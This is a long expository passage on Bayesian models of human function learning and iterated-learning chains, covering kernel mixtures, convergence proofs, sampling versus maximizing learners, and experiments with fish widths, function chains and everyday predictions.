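A Gaussian process with a mean of zero and a single kernel can't express people's preference for increasing lines, because it gives every function the same probability as its mirror image, so y = x is as probable as y = −x. Griffiths and colleagues therefore combined four types of function: lines scattered around y = x, lines scattered around y = 1 − x, quadratics, and smooth curves from a squared-exponential kernel. The learner weights the types by Bayes's rule and uses those weights to average their predictions.

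Griffiths and colleagues gave the four types prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.09 and 0.01. Lucas and colleagues used the proportions 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01 in their later version of the model, or about 88, 11, 1.1 and 0.1 per cent. They took the 8 : 1 ratio from an earlier experiment in which people learned from one another in chains. They had only a rough order for the other types, so they chose the exact numbers themselves.

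Both groups tested their models on the 13 sets of human errors listed in the previous section. The errors of Griffiths and colleagues' full mixture had a correlation of 0.92 with people's errors, compared with 0.83 for ALM and 0.45 for a network that learns polynomial rules. But all six smaller sets of kernels they tried, including lines alone and smooth curves alone, scored 0.92 or 0.93, so errors during learning provide almost no information about which of these priors people have. Both groups had also chosen their prior weights with the known order of difficulty in mind, although they did not tune them to these data.

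Extrapolation separates the models better, but only for the arch. On the linear and exponential functions, every model's predictions correlated at least 0.96 with the students' average answers. A high correlation is easy to get, since a model that answered y = x everywhere would correlate perfectly with people who followed 2.2x + 30. The table gives the correlations for the arch.

| Model | Griffiths and colleagues | Lucas and colleagues |
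|---|---|---|
| EXAM | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Lines only | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Smooth curves only | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Lines, quadratics and smooth curves | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| The full mixture, with several relationships at once | not tested | 0.96 |

EXAM had an advantage here because its designers tuned two parameters separately for each function. The full mixture did much worse in the later paper, which put more weight on lines but also handled noise and other settings differently. A model's fit to the arch therefore depends heavily on parameter values that nobody has measured in people.

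Lucas and colleagues recovered the good fit by letting the learner divide the examples among several relationships. In this model, each new example joins an existing relationship with a probability proportional to the number of examples already in it, or starts a new one with a probability proportional to a fixed parameter. If the parameter is 1, the forty-first example has a 1 in 41 chance of starting a new relationship, and if it is 10, the chance is 1 in 5. In the version that fitted best overall, examples with similar inputs are also more likely to belong to the same relationship.

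This model also reproduced the divided answers of twelve people from the experiments by Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke. But Lucas and colleagues set the parameter to 10 for those data and to 1 for the difficulty and extrapolation data. If the parameter were part of a prior that people bring to every task, one value should fit both sets of data.

The mixture also has no kernel for waves, because Lucas and colleagues judged that a fifth kernel wasn't worth the added complexity. They say it would be easy to add one with a low weight.

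### Learning the kernel from the answers

All these models start from kernels that the researchers chose. Wilson and colleagues instead tried to learn the kernel from people's predictions, by searching for the one that makes those predictions most probable given the examples people saw.

One set of predictions is not enough to estimate a kernel. A covariance describes how the outputs at two inputs vary together across many functions, and a single curve provides only one pair of outputs for those inputs. Wilson and colleagues point out that covariances estimated from a single curve drawn from a Gaussian process usually look nothing like the true kernel. A few curves can be enough to recover many kinds of kernel.

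They checked this in a simulation by drawing 20 data points from one kernel and having a simulated learner with a different kernel make predictions from them. With one set of predictions, their method found only the learner's rapid, short-range variation. With more sets, it also found the long-range correlations and converged on the learner's kernel rather than the one that produced the data.

Most people will not give many independent answers to the same problem, so Wilson and colleagues often treated different people's answers as draws from one shared model. They acknowledge that this is not entirely correct, because people have different biases.

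In one experiment, 20 people extrapolated a series of functions drawn from a rational quadratic kernel. They saw the first function again at the end, after four others. Their extrapolations of it varied a lot the first time and were more confident and accurate the second time. Even then, the kernel learned from their answers had heavier tails than the true one, meaning that people expected outputs at distant inputs to be more closely related than they really were. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a strong prior bias. Expecting straight lines could have the same effect, since the outputs of a linear function are related at any distance. Ten people extrapolated a second series of functions, which combined a complicated pattern with a linear trend, and they seemed to expect such trends more as they went on.

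Wilson and colleagues then asked 40 people to continue a sawtooth and a step function, both of which are difficult for standard kernels because they jump. They clustered the sawtooth answers into three groups and estimated a kernel for each. New curves drawn from these kernels resembled the human answers. People in one group continued the sawtooth sensibly, whereas a flexible kernel fitted only to the training data soon fell back to its average.

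For the step function, they separated the answers that looked reasonable, which took 50 to 200 seconds and varied by no more than 3 units, from the rest. The covariances for the reasonable answers formed blocks, as expected from steps. These results show that some people can continue patterns with jumps, but they are weaker evidence of how common that ability is, because part of the sorting depended on how the answers looked. The estimated covariances also describe people's expectations after they had seen the pattern, so they are closer to a posterior than to a prior.

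### A test of Occam's razor

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether people prefer simpler explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. They drew a function from a squared-exponential kernel, showed people five points from it, and asked them to rank seven curves that fitted the points. One was the true function. Another was the prediction with the length scale that gives the highest marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over all the functions the prior allows. The other five used longer or shorter length scales, which made them smoother or more wiggly. They collected 200 rankings, 50 for each of four sets of points.

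The curve with the best marginal likelihood came first in 37 per cent of the rankings. The true function and the two smoother curves each came first in 15 to 18 per cent, which left at most 18 per cent for the three wigglier curves combined. People also penalized smooth curves less than the marginal likelihood does, and gave a middling rank to one with the lowest marginal likelihood. Simulations by Wilson and colleagues show that maximizing the marginal likelihood tends to overestimate the length scale, which favours curves that are too smooth, and people seem to favour smoothness even more. However, their first choices were spread over several curves, and no single length scale would describe everyone's preference.

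### Kernels built from parts

In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions*, Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues proposed that people understand complicated functions by breaking them into simple parts. They started with three kernels: a linear one, a periodic one for repeating patterns, and a squared-exponential one. Adding or multiplying two kernels gives another valid kernel. For example, the sum of a linear and a periodic kernel describes a wave on a sloping trend, and their product describes a wave whose swings grow with distance from a certain point. They combined at most three kernels and never used one twice, which gives 14 possibilities.

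Their main alternative was the spectral mixture kernel, which Wilson and colleagues had also used. It can approximate any kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs, but it isn't built from recognizable parts. In the first experiment, 52 people saw 20 functions drawn from combined kernels and chose between three continuations of each. They chose the combined kernel's continuation 69 per cent of the time, the spectral mixture's 17 per cent and the squared-exponential's 14 per cent.

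Combined kernels had generated the functions, so these people could have been choosing the most accurate continuation. Schulz and colleagues therefore ran a second version with functions from the spectral mixture, and 65 people still chose the combined kernel's continuation 68 per cent of the time.

This is better evidence of a bias, but it doesn't show that people prefer combinations as such. The spectral mixture can't directly represent a straight trend, and people like straight lines. A learner who had separate kernels for lines, waves and smooth curves but never combined them might also prefer many of the same continuations.

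The next experiments give more direct evidence on this. In each trial, a person chose between the continuation they had last accepted and a new one, with options from all 14 kernels, including the three basic ones. After 30 trials per function, the choices of 51 people across eight generated functions had mostly settled on the kernels that fitted the data well. How often they chose a kernel correlated at 0.91 with how well it accounted for the data.

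The correlation was 0.83 with 51 people and four real data sets, including airline passenger numbers and Google searches for the band Wham!. The participants were not told what the data were. People therefore seem to choose combinations over single parts when the data require them. But every option came from the same set of kernels, so the experiment could not reveal a preference for anything outside it.

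In another experiment, 36 people drew the missing parts of functions themselves. Beyond the data, their drawings were on average 84 units from the combined kernel's prediction, 98 from the squared-exponential's and 110 from the spectral mixture's. Between the data points, the squared-exponential kernel was slightly closer than the combined one, at 56 units versus 58. Combined kernels had again generated the functions, so people who drew them accurately would also be close to the combined kernel's predictions.

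Finally, 50 people judged how well they could predict 40 functions, half from combined kernels and half from the spectral mixture. They rated the functions from combined kernels as more predictable, although the two sets were similar on several measures of complexity. In *Compositional inductive biases in function learning*, Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2017) report that people also remembered such functions better. These results do not depend on which continuations the researchers offered, so they separately support the idea that people understand functions as combinations of parts.

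### Whether a fitted kernel is the human prior

Different priors can produce the same average prediction. Suppose people who have seen (1, 1) and (2, 2) predict 2.9 on average at an input of 4. A squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 3 gives this prediction. So does a mixture that, after those two points, assigns 70 per cent probability to a straight line and 30 per cent to a squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, because 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.29 ≈ 2.9.

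Individual answers could distinguish these priors if people sample from their posterior. With the single kernel, most answers would lie between 2.5 and 3.3. With the mixture, 70 per cent would be 4, and the rest would scatter widely around 0.3. Wilson and colleagues criticize earlier work for discarding this information by averaging over people. But a person who instead reports the mean of their posterior would answer 2.9 every time under either prior.

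Knowing the kernel exactly would still leave some of the prior unknown, because a kernel describes only how pairs of outputs vary together. For example, a function that is always either +1 or −1 and switches between them at random points, on average once every two units, has covariance e⁻ᵈ at distance d. A Gaussian process with the same kernel produces jagged but continuous curves. Someone who expects sudden switches and someone who expects gradual drift could therefore have the same kernel. But if the switches come at predictable points, as in the step function of Wilson and colleagues, the covariances do show where they are.

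The fitted numbers also include the effects of whatever the model leaves out. Lucas and colleagues assume that people remember every example exactly. They call this assumption clearly false and suggest that some of their high noise settings may reflect errors of memory and perception. Wilson and colleagues showed people whole graphs to avoid this problem, but they caution that people may have different biases when they see examples one at a time. Schulz and colleagues accept that other starting kernels and ways of combining them are possible.

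A fitted kernel is therefore one of several descriptions of people's expectations that would fit about as well. Some of its broad features are better supported than its exact numbers. For instance, people also favour lines over curves when they judge directly how common different relations are. But no experiment here establishes that people consider an increasing line 800 times as probable as a smooth curve, as the weights used by Lucas and colleagues imply. They say that their way of fitting models allows only coarse conclusions about priors.

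Better estimates of the prior require answers that depend less on the examples people have just seen. Wilson and colleagues therefore suggest fitting kernels to data from iterated learning, in which each person learns from the previous person's answers.

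## Why chains of learners converge on their prior, and when they do not

When each person learns from the previous person's answers, the original examples matter less with every step, and people's own expectations matter more. Psychologists have run such chains since Frederic Bartlett published his experiments on serial reproduction in 1932. Bartlett showed someone a story or a drawing, asked them to reproduce it from memory, and gave the result to the next person to memorize. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) describes two of his chains. In one, English speakers passed on a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and dropped many of its supernatural details or replaced them with things familiar in English culture. In the other, an owl-like Egyptian hieroglyph turned into a cat. Bartlett concluded that people's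 cultural expectations bias what they reconstruct, and that a chain exaggerates the bias.

In iterated learning, each learner sees some data and, instead of memorizing them, forms a hypothesis about what produced them. The learner then uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. The linguist Simon Kirby introduced a model of this process in 2001 to study how languages change. Griffiths and Kalish worked out what happens in such a chain if every learner follows Bayes's rule.

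### The convergence proof

Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, and every learner starts out 70 per cent sure of A. A learner who holds A produces the datum a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. A learner who holds B produces them with the probabilities reversed. Each learner sees one datum, samples a hypothesis from their posterior, and produces one datum for the next learner.

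A learner who sees a gives A a posterior probability of 0.63/0.66, about 95 per cent. After b, the posterior probability of A is 0.07/0.34, about 21 per cent. If the previous learner held B, the next one chooses A with probability 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 = 0.281. If the previous learner held A, the next one chooses B with probability 0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.794 = 0.120.

The share s of learners who hold A stops changing when moves from A to B are as common as moves from B to A. This requires 0.120s = 0.281(1 − s), which gives s = 0.7, the prior probability of A.

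The same result holds for any set of hypotheses. Suppose the previous learner's hypothesis has the probabilities given by the prior. A datum d then appears with probability P(d), the denominator in Bayes's rule. The next learner chooses h with probability

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ [P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)] P(d) = P(h) Σ P(d | h) = P(h)

where each sum runs over all possible data. The last step works because the probabilities of all the data that h could produce add up to one. The prior is therefore a stationary distribution of the chain, and nothing in the argument depends on what the hypotheses are or how many examples each learner sees.

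This shows that a chain stays at the prior once it is there. To show that it gets there, Griffiths and Kalish use the theory of Markov chains, which are random sequences where each state depends only on the one before. A Markov chain with finitely many states settles into the same distribution from any start if every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not cycle at fixed intervals. In the example, the difference between 70 per cent and the chance that a learner holds A is multiplied by 1 − 0.281 − 0.120 = 0.599 with each learner. If the first learner holds B, that chance is 28 per cent after one step, 55 after three, 65 after five and 69.6 after ten. If the first learner holds A, it is 88, 76, 72 and 70.2 per cent at the same steps.

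Griffiths and Kalish also noticed that the chain carries out a standard statistical procedure called Gibbs sampling. This can be seen by listing how often each hypothesis and datum should occur together, which is the likelihood times the prior:

| | Datum a | Datum b |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Suppose a crowd of people each hold a hypothesis and a datum in these proportions. If everyone keeps their datum and draws a new hypothesis from the posterior, the people with a again split 63 to 3 and the people with b again split 7 to 27. If everyone then keeps their hypothesis and draws a new datum, the people with each hypothesis also split as before. Repeating the two steps leads to the proportions in the table from almost any start. Statisticians use this to sample from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. Learners in a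 chain alternate between the same two steps, so their hypotheses end up being samples from their own prior.

The columns of the table show that, in the long run, an observer would see *a* 66 per cent of the time and *b* 34 per cent. Griffiths and Kalish point out that this also holds if learners predict the next datum by averaging over all hypotheses instead of committing to one.

### What the proof assumes

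The proof needs five assumptions:

- All learners consider the same hypotheses and have the same prior over them.
- Each learner's data come from one previous learner and from nowhere else.
- Learners know how likely each hypothesis is to produce each datum, so their likelihood is correct.
- Learners sample from their posterior.
- Every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not cycle.

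Griffiths and Kalish relax the second assumption slightly. In a very large population where each newcomer learns from one randomly chosen member, the share holding each hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, as long as no hypothesis helps its holders spread it.

A wrong likelihood changes where the chain settles. Suppose learners believe that people produce the datum matching their hypothesis 90 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 60 per cent. The learners then trust the data too much, and the share of A settles at 59 per cent instead of 70. A response habit, such as copying the length of one bar onto the next in an experiment with bars, can also shift the result. If people who hold B produce datum a 30 per cent of the time instead of 10, and learners don't know this, the share of A settles at 78 per cent.

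The last assumption fails if production is perfect. Each learner then knows exactly what the previous one believed, so the first learner's hypothesis lasts for ever. If production is nearly perfect, the chain changes very slowly. If people produce the matching datum 99 per cent of the time, a chain at A stays there for 71 learners on average. An experiment with a chain of 20 people would probably show no change.

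### Learners who maximize

Griffiths and Kalish also studied chains of maximizers, learners who always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the example, these learners choose A after a, and B after b, because b raises the probability of B to 79 per cent. The hypothesis changes only when a learner produces the less likely datum, which happens 10 per cent of the time under either hypothesis. In the long run, the chain therefore spends half its time on each. Any prior for A between 0.1 and 0.9 would give the same result.

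If people produce the matching datum only 60 per cent of the time, a learner who sees b still gives A a posterior of 0.28/0.46, or 61 per cent, so every learner chooses A whatever they see.

The table compares the two kinds of learner. Each chain starts with a learner who holds B, and the number of steps is how many more learners it takes for the chance of A to come within one percentage point of its final value.

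| Probability of the matching datum | Sampling: final share of A | Steps | Maximizing: final share of A | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70% | 2 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 9 | 50% | 18 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 89 | 50% | 194 |

Although all the learners have the same 70/30 prior, an experimenter who wrongly assumed they were sampling would conclude from the first maximizing chain that people are certain of A, and from the others that people have no preference.

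The amount of data each learner sees also affects where chains of maximizers settle. With a matching probability of 0.6, the share of A settles at 92 per cent if each maximizer sees three data points instead of one, and at 82 per cent if each sees eleven. For sampling learners, the final share is 70 per cent in both cases.

These results bear on why languages resemble one another. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) shows that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, gives an example with maximizing learners. A language in their model assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as a real language may assign verbs to patterns of conjugation. There are 256 possible languages, and a language is completely regular if all four meanings are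 in the same class. The prior favours regularity only slightly, giving each completely regular language a probability of 0.0058 and each language with every meaning in a different class a probability of 0.0034. Speakers choose the wrong class 5 per cent of the time.

Dowman and colleagues list probabilities for single languages. Multiplying them by the number of languages of each type gives these totals:

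| Type of language | Number | Prior | After a chain, 10 examples each | After a chain, 3 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four meanings in one class | 4 | 2.3% | 58% | 84% |
| Three in one class, one in another | 48 | 21% | 36% | 16% |
| Two in each of two classes | 36 | 15% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Two in one class, the others each alone | 144 | 53% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| All in different classes | 24 | 8.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

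With sampling learners, the last two columns would match the prior. With maximizing learners, four languages that together had 2.3 per cent of the prior end up with most of the probability, and the type that had more than half of the prior nearly disappears. This happens because a maximizer compares single hypotheses, and each completely regular language is slightly more probable than any language of another type, even though the irregular languages are much more probable as a group. Dowman and colleagues conclude that the strength of the bias often has no effect on the outcome, and that how the prior ranks the languages matters most.

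Griffiths and Kalish found a similar result when they compared four compositional languages, in which parts of an utterance stand for parts of its meaning, with 256 languages that could assign any word to any meaning. They gave each group half of the prior probability, so each compositional language had a prior 64 times higher than each of the others. Maximizers who saw only one or two examples always chose a compositional language, while learners who sampled ended up split equally between the two groups.

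Maximizing also corresponds to a statistical algorithm. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm estimates the parameters of a model when some of the variables are hidden. For example, a set of points may come from several clusters, and which point belongs to which cluster may be unknown. EM uses its current estimate of the clusters to calculate the probability that each point belongs to each one, uses those probabilities to improve the estimate, and repeats. A version called stochastic EM guesses the hidden values at random in each round instead of using their probabilities.

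A chain of maximizers can be treated as a form of stochastic EM in which the data passed between learners are the hidden values. There are no observed data, so only the prior distinguishes one hypothesis from another. Results about stochastic EM suggest that the chain will settle around the hypotheses with the highest prior, and vary more if its hypotheses change more often. Griffiths and Kalish call this a rough characterization, and note that statisticians have no explicit results for discrete hypotheses.

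The chain can even reverse the prior's ranking if one hypothesis is harder to pass on than the other. Suppose A has a prior of 0.6 and B has a prior of 0.4. Holders of A produce a 60 per cent of the time and b otherwise, while holders of B produce b 95 per cent of the time and a otherwise. Maximizers, who choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, choose A after seeing a and B after seeing b. The chain therefore switches from A to B 40 per cent of the time, but from B to A only 5 per cent of the time. The share of A settles at about 11 per cent, although every learner thought A more likely before seeing any data.

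### How much of the prior is left

*Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues that, if Kirby and colleagues are right, the strength of a constraint on learning may have nothing to do with how consistently it appears across languages. A linguist then couldn't infer a strong bias from the fact that nearly all languages share a property. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* argues against a stronger reading, that the learner's biology no longer matters. The prior is still central to these models because the outcome depends on how it interacts with transmission.

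For measuring priors, the important question is whether learners sample or maximize. Griffiths and Kalish say that, despite the evidence of probability matching, researchers had not studied this question in depth for language learning. People may also do something between the two. If the learners in the 70/30 example square their posterior odds before sampling, the share of A settles at 62 per cent when the matching probability is 0.9, and at 83 per cent when it is 0.6. Moderate sharpening therefore causes moderate errors, but their direction depends on how informative the data are.

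Lucas and colleagues took their 8:1 ratio from an earlier chain experiment. It describes a prior only if the people in that experiment were sampling, which is also uncertain.

### Learners with different priors

A chain reveals the learners' prior only if they all share the same one. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) point out in *When Extremists Win* that this assumption is often unreasonable. Three simulation studies in the conference version suggest that the learners with the most extreme biases systematically distort the chain.

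The two-hypothesis example shows why. If a learner has a prior p for A and samples, the probability of moving the chain from B to A is cp, and the probability of moving it from A to B is c(1 − p), where

c = P(a | A) P(a | B) / P(a) + P(b | A) P(b | B) / P(b)

c is close to 1 for people whose answers hardly depend on what they saw, and close to 0 for people who nearly always adopt the previous learner's hypothesis. If each learner comes at random from a mixed population, the share of A settles at the average of everyone's priors for A, each weighted by that person's c.

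Suppose 90 per cent of the population are moderates, with a prior of 0.7 for A, and the rest are extremists, with a prior of 0.01. The average prior is 0.63. But c is 0.40 for moderates and 0.93 for extremists, so each extremist counts more than twice as much as a moderate, and the share of A settles at 0.56. If half the population are extremists, the average prior is 0.36 and the share of A settles at 0.22.

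Learners with extreme priors influence a chain more than moderates do because they nearly always return it to the state they favour, whereas moderates often pass on what they received. Equally extreme groups on opposite sides can cancel out, so an experimenter can't tell from the chain alone whether people are all undecided or divided into two camps. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a modelling study of language change, describes the effect of mixing different learners as indirect and opaque.

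An experimenter can avoid the problem by giving each person their own chain. In Xu and Griffiths's second experiment, people saw their own earlier answers as stimuli, mixed with other trials so they would not notice.

### Several teachers, or facts as well as teachers

People usually learn from more than one teacher. Suppose each member of a large population sees two data, each from a different randomly chosen member of the previous generation, but treats both as the work of one person. With the original priors and a matching probability of 0.9, the share of A settles at 84 per cent, although everyone samples from their posterior. Two data that agree convince a learner almost completely, even though they come from people who may hold different hypotheses, so a majority for A reinforces itself. If learners used only one of the two data, the share would return to 70 per cent, the prior probability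 of A.

When learners have more teachers, the starting point can permanently affect what the population believes. If each learner sees ten data from ten different people, a population in which 95 per cent hold A stays almost entirely with A, and the same is true of B. Longer chains would not remove this effect, because the population has two stable states.

Learners may also get evidence from the world. Suppose each person in a chain sees one datum from the previous learner and one from a natural process for which B is true. A learner who has not been told which datum came from where can still use Bayes's rule correctly, since both bear on whether A or B is true. The share of learners choosing A then settles at 32 per cent, well below the prior of 70 per cent but above the 16 per cent who would choose A after seeing two data from the world. This result reflects both the evidence from the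 world and people's prior, but it doesn't show on its own how much each contributes.

A belief that has passed through many people is not a clean record of human priors, partly because people also learn from the world. A proverb about the weather, for example, may have survived because people find it easy to believe or because the weather has kept confirming it. In the laboratory, an experimenter can ensure that each participant learns only from the previous one.

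### Reconstruction from noisy memory

Xu and Griffiths applied the same mathematics to Bartlett's method. In their account, people reproduce a stimulus much as they would estimate a length from a blurry glimpse, the example used earlier. Suppose the stimulus is a length x, the person's prior has a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀, and perception adds noise with a standard deviation σₓ. The person's average reproduction is then

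w x + (1 − w) μ₀, where w = 1 / (1 + σₓ² / σ₀²)

This pulls each answer towards the mean of the prior, but it makes answers more accurate on average because it discounts the noise. In a chain, the distance between the average answer and μ₀ is multiplied by w at each step. In the glimpse example, the standard deviation is 1 for the noise and 2 for the prior, so w is 0.8 and about a tenth of the original distance remains after ten reproductions. More noise lowers w, which makes the chain converge faster.

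If people sample a length from their posterior and then add the same amount of noise when they reproduce it, the chain settles into the prior widened by the noise, with the prior's mean and a variance of σₓ² + σ₀². Xu and Griffiths also considered people who reproduce a sampled length perfectly, and people who remember the most probable length but reproduce it with noise. All three final distributions have the prior's mean, but with the numbers above their standard deviations are 2.24, 1.49 and 1.67, while the prior's is 2. Xu and Griffiths say that data cannot distinguish between the three models, so the centre of such a chain is a more trustworthy guide to the prior than its width.

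They tested the theory with pictures of fish that differed only in width. In the first experiment, students learned to tell fish-farm fish from ocean fish. One group's farm fish averaged 3.66 cm wide, and the other's averaged 4.72 cm. Each student then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted another fish to match it. The first student in each group saw 120 widths spread evenly over the range, and each later student saw the widths the previous student had produced.

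The average widths were almost the same after the first student, at 4.22 and 4.21 cm. After 18 students they were 3.20 and 3.68 cm. This difference was reliable and in the expected direction, but less than half as large as the difference in training. When individuals had their own chains, the averages settled at 3.32 and 4.01 cm.

Xu and Griffiths thought students had combined their training with an earlier belief that fish are narrower. A third experiment without training supports this. Its chains started at 2.63, 4.19 and 5.76 cm, and the average answer in the last 20 trials was 3.54 cm. The widest chains had narrowed and the narrowest had widened, so people were not simply making every fish narrower.

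However, the group with narrow farm fish produced widths of 3.20 and 3.32 cm, which can't be a compromise between 3.54 and 3.66 cm. This may be chance, or people may have had a small habit of setting the fish too narrow, in addition to their expectations. A chain amplifies small response habits as well as small preferences. Answers in the first experiment imply that w was about 0.66, so making each fish 0.1 cm too narrow would lower the end of the chain by 0.1/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.3 cm. A chain that started with very narrow fish would still rise.

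A fourth experiment tested whether chains can show the shape of a prior as well as its centre. Students learned that red fish were usually about 3.66 cm wide and blue fish about 4.72 cm. In one condition, they then reproduced grey fish that could be of either kind. Two clusters fit the answers better than one for 18 of 34 students by a standard statistical test, and for 15 or 22 by two other criteria. When the fish were coloured, two clusters fit better for 34 of 35 students. At least some people's chains therefore kept two peaks instead of merging them into one.

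### Checks an experimenter can run

The most common check for convergence is to start chains in very different places and see whether they meet. Xu and Griffiths did this with their narrow, medium and wide fish, and found that most people's chains took about 20 trials to meet. They analysed only the later trials. They also excluded people whose chains never met, so these experiments can't show how often chains fail to converge.

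When chains from different starting points reach the same distribution, the starting points have probably stopped influencing them, but that distribution is not necessarily the prior. In the two-hypothesis example, maximizers reach 50/50 from either start, and a mixed population also reaches its distorted average from either start. A chain that has not moved may already be at the prior or may be slow to change. Many short chains from different starts help distinguish these cases, whereas successive answers in one long chain are similar and so carry less information than the same number of independent answers.

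Changing the amount of data is a better test of sampling. If learners share a prior, sample from their posterior, and know how the data arise, giving them three examples instead of one will slow the chain but not change where it settles. If learners choose the most probable hypothesis instead, the extra examples often will change where it settles. If both sets of chains have run long enough to settle, a difference in their final results shows that some assumption has failed, though not which one. Chains with more data take longer to settle.

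An experimenter can also check whether each answer depends only on the one before. Xu and Griffiths correlated each answer with the one two steps earlier, controlling for the answer in between. The correlations were 0.04 and 0.01 when each answer came from a new person, and 0.07 and 0.11 on average when people had their own chains. Someone who remembered their earlier answers and tried to be consistent would have produced a stronger correlation.

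Finally, experimenters can use a task for which they already know something about the prior, because they taught it, as with the fish, or because it has been measured in other ways. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky did this in 2007 with functions, where people's preference for straight lines was already well known.

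## What chains of human learners have revealed

### Chains of function learners

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky arranged 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette into 32 chains of nine. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar whose length stood for an input from 1 to 100, then used a slider to set the height of a vertical bar, which stood for the output. During training, a third bar showed the correct height, and a student who was off by more than 5 units had to match it before going on. Each student saw 50 training pairs once each and then answered 50 test inputs without feedback, 25 of them from training and 25 new. The test inputs and the student's answers became the next student's training pairs, though the students did not know this.

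The first student in each family learned one of four relations, with eight families for each: y = x, y = 101 − x, a U-shaped curve, or a random pairing of inputs and outputs. Of the 32 families, 28 ended up producing a straight line with a positive slope, usually within a few generations. Three settled on a line with a negative slope, and one had not settled by the end.

All eight families that began with y = 101 − x produced a clear negative line for at least one generation, as did three other families. The students could therefore learn a negative line well enough to pass it on, but within nine generations seven of these eleven families had ended on a positive line.

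This result agrees with the earlier evidence from how quickly people learn positive lines and how probable they judge them, but only on the line's direction and straightness. Kalish and his co-authors tracked convergence with the correlation between each student's answers and y = x, which is the same for every line with a positive slope. The two bars had different scales, so a student who copied the length of the first bar in centimetres would have produced y = 1.2x and scored almost perfectly. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an expectation about functions from a habit of copying bars.

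The three negative families are too few to determine the prior's weights. They make up about 10 per cent of the 31 families that settled, but the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 2 to 26 per cent, which gives odds in favour of positive lines of between about 50 to 1 and 3 to 1. The 8 to 1 ratio that Lucas and colleagues used falls inside this range, but so do many others. Kalish and his co-authors say that they would need significantly more data to confirm that the chains had reached their stationary distribution and to map it in detail. The same three researchers were less careful in *The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009), which describes all the chains as having reliably converged on positive lines.

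### Lifespans, films and pharaohs

Chains of function learning can be checked only against other laboratory behaviour. Everyday quantities such as lifespans and film earnings allow a better check, because statisticians can measure them. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to predict such totals from a single number, for example how much a film will earn in all if it has earned $40 million so far.

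Their Bayesian model assumes the person encounters the film at a random point in its run, so any amount up to the total is equally likely. The likelihood of seeing t when the total is T is then 1/T, and the posterior is proportional to the prior probability of T divided by T, for totals of at least t. The best guess depends on the shape of the prior. Film takings follow a power law, in which a few films make a fortune and most make little. If the prior falls as 1/T^1.5, for instance, the median prediction is always about 1.6 times the takings so far, or $63 million for this film. Lifespans have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so the prediction barely changes with age until the person is old.

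People's median answers matched the Bayesian model, but each person had given only one answer per quantity. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2008) that the match might come from averaging over many people who each know very little. In their model, a person remembers a few cases and answers with the smallest one above the given number, so someone who remembers deaths at 40, 80 and 84 would predict that a man of 50 will die at 80. If the number exceeds every remembered case, the person adds a fixed percentage to it. With only two memories per person, this model reproduced the averages at least as well as the Bayesian one.

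Lewandowsky and his colleagues used chains to decide between the two. After each answer, the computer picked a random number between zero and that answer and later asked the person to predict a total from it. A person who relied on two remembered totals would soon get stuck, because every new number would fall below the smaller total and the answer would always be that total. A Bayesian sampler's answers would keep varying and, over many trials, follow the prior.

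The experimenters tested 35 people in Australia and Louisiana. Each person worked through eight chains of 20 trials, mixed together in random order, and each chain began from one of five numbers. Answers from different starting numbers stopped differing significantly after one to four trials. This is weak evidence of convergence, because a strict test with only about seven people per starting number could have missed real differences. However, the median answers also seemed to converge within about five trials.

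The analysis used the last ten trials of six chains. The researchers left out the duration of marriages because it differs between the two countries, and time spent waiting on hold because nobody knows its true distribution. The errors in the table measure how far each model's predicted distribution was from people's answers, in the units of each quantity. The slope is how much a person's answer rose when the number they were given rose by one.

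| Quantity | Bayesian model's error | Two-memory model's error | Average slope | People with a slope of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings | 34.6 | 125.2 | 0.86 | 1 of 35 |
| Length of poems | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Lifespan | 7.4 | 6.4 | 0.22 | 9 |
| Reign of pharaohs | 3.3 | 16.9 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Film running times | 10.7 | 18.6 | 0.13 | 16 |
| Cake baking times | 7.0 | 10.9 | 0.22 | 5 |

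The slopes are the clearest evidence against the two-memory model, which predicts a slope of zero for nearly everyone after ten trials. The slopes for lifespans and running times are small, but the Bayesian model also predicts small slopes for these quantities.

The errors are harder to interpret because the Bayesian predictions took into account the numbers that people actually saw, which came from the same people's earlier answers. If someone's answers drifted too high, the predictions would drift up with them. The two-memory predictions came from separate simulations, so they did not shift with people's answers in this way. People's answers were spread differently from the real distributions for pharaohs and film takings, and had a somewhat different shape for running times and cakes.

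Even so, people's answers differed greatly between quantities in the way the real distributions do. This also rules out fatigue as an alternative explanation of the chains, because tired people would drift the same way in every chain, towards whatever answer is easiest.

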